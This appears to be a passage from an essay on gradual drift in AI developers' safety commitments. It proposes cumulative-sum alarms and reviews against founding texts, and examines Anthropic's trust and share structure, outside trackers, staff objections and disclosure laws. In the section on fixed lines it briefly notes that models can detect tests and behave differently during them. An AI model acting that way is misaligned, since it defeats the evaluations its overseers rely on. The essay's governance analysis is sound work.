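x(t) is the size of the latest step away from the baseline, and a step back toward it counts as negative. The allowance k is how much movement per step the organization treats as normal. S(t), the running score after step t, starts at 0 and can't fall below 0. An alarm sounds when S(t) exceeds a limit, h.

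Suppose a change of 1 unit is as large as giving up a founding commitment. The organization takes steps of 0.3 units, with an allowance of k = 0.1 and an alarm threshold of h = 1. The score rises by 0.2 a step, so it reaches 1.0 at the fifth step and sets off the alarm at the sixth, at 1.2. By then the organization has moved 1.8 units. A per-step review that stops only changes larger than 1 unit would never stop any of these steps, however many the organization took.

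If the organization instead alternated between moving 0.3 away and 0.3 back, the score would switch between 0.2 and 0, and the alarm would correctly stay silent. Because the score can't fall below 0, a board also can't use good years to offset later cuts.

A manager who knows the allowance can get around the test by splitting a change of 0.3 into three changes of 0.1, which leave the score at 0. Scoring all the changes in a quarter together would prevent that, but an organization that moved 0.1 every quarter could still move 10 units in 25 years without an alarm. Factories usually reset the score after an alarm, once they have repaired the machine. If a board approved the drift and then reset the score, the organization could move another 1.8 units before the next alarm. A developer would therefore also need a plain total of all movement since the baseline, which nobody may reset. If that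 total had a limit of 3, 30 steps of 0.1 would reach it.

### Putting a number on a governance change

Governance changes have no standard unit of size, so someone has to judge how large each one is. One simple method is to list the commitments in the founding text and score each change by what it does to them: 0 if it leaves a commitment intact, 0.3 if it narrows one, 1 if it removes one, and a negative number if it strengthens one.

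The scorers would have to decide whether a new commitment can make up for the loss of an old one. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy and, in a footnote, widened the exception to its promise to pause. If the two changes scored −0.3 and +0.3, the total would be 0 and would not reflect the wider exception. Scoring each commitment separately avoids this.

The people who propose a change shouldn't score it. Outside auditors or a board committee with its own staff could do it instead, and having two scorers work separately would show how much the score depends on who gives it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI on six dimensions and warned that another analyst might reasonably disagree on borderline ratings, since he had made all 36 alone. A governance score would be at least as rough. Scorers might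 disagree over whether a change deserves 0.2 or 0.4, but that hardly matters if eight changes in a row score positive.

Rost's accountability test, which he takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, is useful for comparing safeguards against drift. An overseer must be able to see what the developer does, require it to explain its actions, and impose consequences. He rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on all three. Yet the FDA cleared a faulty hip implant through a chain of comparisons with earlier devices. Even a powerful and well-informed overseer can miss accumulated change if its rules focus its review on the latest step.

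| Device | What triggers it | Who acts | Who can remove it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | A condition set in advance | Usually the developer's managers | The board | Managers redefine the condition as they approach it |
| Dated review | The calendar, or a major event | The board or an outside reviewer | The board, unless a law requires it | It becomes a formality |
| Controlling trust | The trustees' own judgment | Trustees, mainly through the directors they choose | People named in the trust's rules | Trustees do nothing |
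| Outside tracker | A change in a published text | Journalists and campaigners | Nobody, but a developer can publish less | It sees wording and has no power |
| Staff | An employee's own judgment | Employees | Nobody, but objectors leave | Staff share in the profits |

### Fixed lines

A fixed line works best when anyone can see whether the developer has crossed it. This is hard to see with a capability threshold because someone has to measure the model's capabilities, and Rost points out that recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. A model might stay below the threshold in testing and exceed it in use.

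A more ordinary weakness of tripwires is that the company that would have to stop usually also controls their wording. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. If looser rules took effect a year after they were announced and stricter rules took effect immediately, the old standard would have applied to that model, and Anthropic could still have relaxed it for later ones. The delay would also keep a foolish rule in place for another year, which is a long time in AI, so the developer could let an outside body waive it.

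Lines about resources are easier to check, because an auditor can count people and computing hours much more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. OpenAI made this kind of promise to its Superalignment team but gave outsiders no way to check it.

A line also lasts longer if nobody profits from crossing it. Charitable assignment in British building societies works this way. OpenAI's profit cap followed a similar principle but lasted only six years. OpenAI needed money from the same investors the cap limited, and it could remove the cap without any outsider's consent until the attorneys general became involved.

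### Dated reviews against the first version

Nuclear operators in many countries review a plant's accumulated changes every ten years, whether or not anything seems wrong. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, so an AI developer would need a review at least yearly. It would also need one before any event that changes who holds power, such as a share sale or a very large investment.

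The reviewers would compare the first version with the current one and list every commitment that had weakened or disappeared. The board would then vote on each item, either restoring it or giving it up openly. The vote makes the directors responsible for the cumulative change as well as for their own latest step.

Anthropic already has an outside party check every year whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. That check is valuable, but it doesn't cover rules Anthropic has dropped.

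A board can undermine a scheduled review by choosing a recent baseline, which hides earlier changes. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, for example, protects the 2025 wording of its mission. A developer may have good reasons to replace its founding text, since founders make mistakes, but it can keep the old text in the comparison so that readers see how far it has moved from both versions.

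### Anthropic's trust and its special shares

Anthropic said that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because its directors would still be accountable only to shareholders. In 2023 it therefore announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose most of its board.

The trust kept this power when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists five classes of stock. The table combines the filing with details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

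| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes together |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
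| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Together, the trust and the founders can choose every director. Ordinary shareholders can't elect anyone unless the founders let them or most of the founders can't agree on how to vote. If they can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the company's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act through advice and their choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article from a few days earlier, reports that the trust can also block major decisions, under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. Both accounts can be true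 if the trust mostly blocks decisions through the directors it chooses. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, found that the certificate of incorporation also requires Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model.

On paper, the trust does well on Rost's three tests. It receives information, can question the directors it chose, and can replace them.

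The same post on LessWrong shows how such a power can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. In early October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive has the casting vote in a tie. So for more than four months the trust, which was meant to control a majority of the board, controlled only half of it, and Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines. A careful search for a director without conflicts of interest can easily take that long, and there is no sign that any vote did split. But a rule that an empty seat triggers a deadline or a temporary appointment would have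 been easy to adopt.

### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers set out three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect most directors, they could instead agree on one with the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the terms without the trustees, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

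In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If he is right, the trust's most likely opponents have changed. The earlier rule guarded against trustees who cost investors too much money. Now outside investors can't remove the trust by themselves, which helps protect it from shareholder pressure. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies employees with large stakes in future profits as one of the main sources of drift, and they now share the power to overrule the trust. Class E shares give their holders no financial stake, but those holders usually own other stock that does. Whether the new arrangement is safer or riskier than the old one depends on whether Anthropic's staff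 care more about its mission than its investors do.

The founders' power may also end before the trust's. Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Once Class F lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace them all at one meeting, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until the lapse and the trust to run it afterwards, so the trust would matter most after the people who designed it had left.

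### Who polices the trustees

A trust's beneficiaries can usually sue its trustees, but Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites Anthropic's legal advisers, who say that the company can sue the trustees, and so can stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These stockholders would probably sue trustees who damaged the company, but they have no obvious reason to sue trustees who allow a profitable and dangerous product, which is the failure the trust exists to prevent.

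The trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. This protects them from the company, but a group that chooses its own successors can also drift through a series of sensible appointments. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its membership partly supports him, since none of the four made a career in AI safety. But an economist who has stood up to politicians and markets might be better at refusing a chief executive than a safety researcher would be.

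*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research suggesting that European companies owned by foundations do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as something like owners. Short terms and part-time roles make trustees less likely to see themselves this way. Anthropic's trust could have a few full-time staff whom the company can't dismiss, including a safety researcher who reports directly to the trustees. The trust could also publish a yearly account of the decisions it questioned and what happened next. Publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement that goes with it, as loops asked Anthropic to do, would let outsiders see who can change the rules.

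None of these measures would settle whether the trustees would use their power when doing so was expensive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that the shares began trading in the same week as the third anniversary of Altman's firing at OpenAI, and asks who at Anthropic can say no. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Trustees who stopped a product would have to ask for more patience and would see the cost in the share price within minutes.

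### Outside trackers

Journalists found OpenAI's edit to its military policy and Google's deleted list by comparing old and new pages. Some campaigners now do this systematically. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, keeps a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones.

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high risk for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it would clarify the ambiguous wording. A tracker is useful in such cases because it keeps the old wording, so people can check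 whether a clarification also loosens the requirement.

A tracker can't demand an explanation or impose a penalty, so it depends on reporters, regulators and employees to act on what it finds. Trackers are also easy to pressure. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other critics in the company's lawsuit with Musk, whom OpenAI suspected of funding them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, denied receiving money from Musk and said the subpoena had made it hard to get insurance. Regulators could make trackers less vulnerable by keeping a public archive of every version of every framework, so that the record wouldn't depend on one small group or on the developers' own websites.

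### Staff who object

Employees have changed what AI developers do more than any formal mechanism has, sometimes by securing limits on the company and sometimes by opposing its board. In 2018, pressure from Google's staff led the company to list weapons and surveillance uses it would not pursue. OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision to fire Altman.

Speaking out alone is much harder. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them or take back shares. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization.

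California's SB 53 legally requires part of this. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Its protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

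An employee who notices the fifth small loosening of a policy usually can't point to a specific danger or a violation, since the company followed its own procedure each time. Anthropic's anonymous channel doesn't cover this kind of concern, because staff use it to report possible violations of the current policy. Developers could give employees a second way to raise concerns, about how far the company has moved. For example, an anonymous annual survey could ask staff how well current practice matches the founding commitments, and the company could publish the answers by length of service.

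Length of service matters because people who joined recently can't remember the baseline. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only one employee in eight has been there for at least three years. The employees who object most strongly are also the most likely to resign.

An employee can also set a tripwire for herself by writing down, before she joins, what would make her leave. This is Quinn's solution to the self-torturer's problem. Whether it works depends on what she writes. A promise to resign if Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause would have covered the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, but a promise to resign over a serious violation of the policy wouldn't have, since Anthropic changed the policy instead of breaking it.

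### What the disclosure laws require

Governments have begun to regulate changes to safety frameworks as well as the frameworks themselves. The California and New York laws apply to developers that have trained very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Text | What a developer must do when it changes its framework | Regular review |
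|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | After a material change, publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | At least once a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, in force from January 2027 | The same | At least once a year |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Record how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date, and send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days | At least every 12 months |

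The two state laws and the European code don't require a developer to compare its framework with the first version. A justification for a change tends to explain how the new text differs from the version just before it. In their yearly assessment, companies that sign the European code must report failures to follow their framework since the last assessment, which also reviews one step at a time.

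Because the state laws require developers to justify only "material" changes, a developer can make ten changes that are each too small to count and never explain their total. The per-step limit of 1 in the cumulative-sum example leaves the same gap. The European code is stricter because its log must cover every update. But the public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

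A developer may also keep more than one document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. If the law covers that document rather than the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic doesn't have to justify changes to the policy. It usually gives reasons anyway, but when version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy's categories, Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text.

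The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. These audits could supply the missing comparison if auditors went back to a developer's earliest framework and listed what had since been removed, but not if they checked only whether the developer had followed its current framework.

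Legislators could close most of the gap with one sentence requiring each justification to list every commitment that the developer has removed or weakened since its first published framework. They would have to specify which version counts as the first. If they chose the first version filed under the new laws, Anthropic's list would begin in 2026, after it had already made most of its changes.

Even without that sentence, the laws make drift easier to trace. Each material change now leaves a dated text and a reason, so if someone keeps the old versions, an outsider can assemble the series of changes, which is most of what a cumulative review needs.

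### False alarms

Any alarm that catches drift will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong, and making false alarms rarer delays the detection of real drift. Suppose an organization is equally likely at each step to move 0.5 units away from its baseline or 0.5 units back. With k = 0.1 and h = 1, the cumulative-sum test will produce its first false alarm after about 14 steps on average. Raising h to 2 increases that to about 62 steps, but the test then catches a steady drift of 0.3 at the eleventh step instead of the sixth.

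A false alarm that blocks the next change might stop a developer from replacing a test that no longer works. If the alarm only requires the board to review the whole record and vote, a false one takes up an afternoon. Most alarms should therefore lead to a review, and developers should reserve automatic stops for a few changes that would be very hard to undo. However, directors may get used to approving whatever they review. Publishing each alarm, with the vote and the reasons, would at least show outsiders whether the board had ever rejected a change.

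### Rules that bind only the careful

A developer that stops when its competitors don't may lose its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause, and it is a reasonable objection to any tripwire that makes one company stop alone. But the objection is weak against a yearly comparison with the first version, which would take a few people a few weeks and wouldn't delay any models. It is also weaker against disclosure laws, because they bind every large developer within their reach.

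For lines that do require a stop, the default matters even when a promise depends on competitors. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic reversed its default in 2026. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both rules might lead to the same safeguards in the end, but the old one would have required Anthropic to announce and defend each reduction, leaving a dated record. Under the new one, Anthropic can leave its safeguards as they are and has no decision to explain.

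### Removing the tripwires themselves

A developer can also weaken its safeguards against drift one at a time, with a good reason for each change. A commentator quoted by Fortune in June 2026 predicted that if investors disliked OpenAI's structure, the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement of October 2025. OpenAI has not publicly made such a request, but if it did, the request would probably concern one inconvenient clause.

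One defence is to score changes to the safeguards more heavily than other changes. In the cumulative-sum example, any weakening of the alarm, the scoring method or the reviewer's independence could count as more than 1.1, which would set off the alarm at once. Another defence is to require an outside body's consent for these changes, as OpenAI's company needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission.

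Several bodies give more protection than one only if different pressures act on them. Suppose three bodies must all agree before a developer can remove a safeguard, and each has a 20% chance of giving way over ten years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three give way is 0.8%. If the same pressure moves all of them, it could be as high as 20%. At Anthropic, the founders and employees both own shares, so a fall in the share price would put pressure on both. The trustees own no shares. Neither does a regulator, but it answers to politicians, who may change their minds for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's share price.
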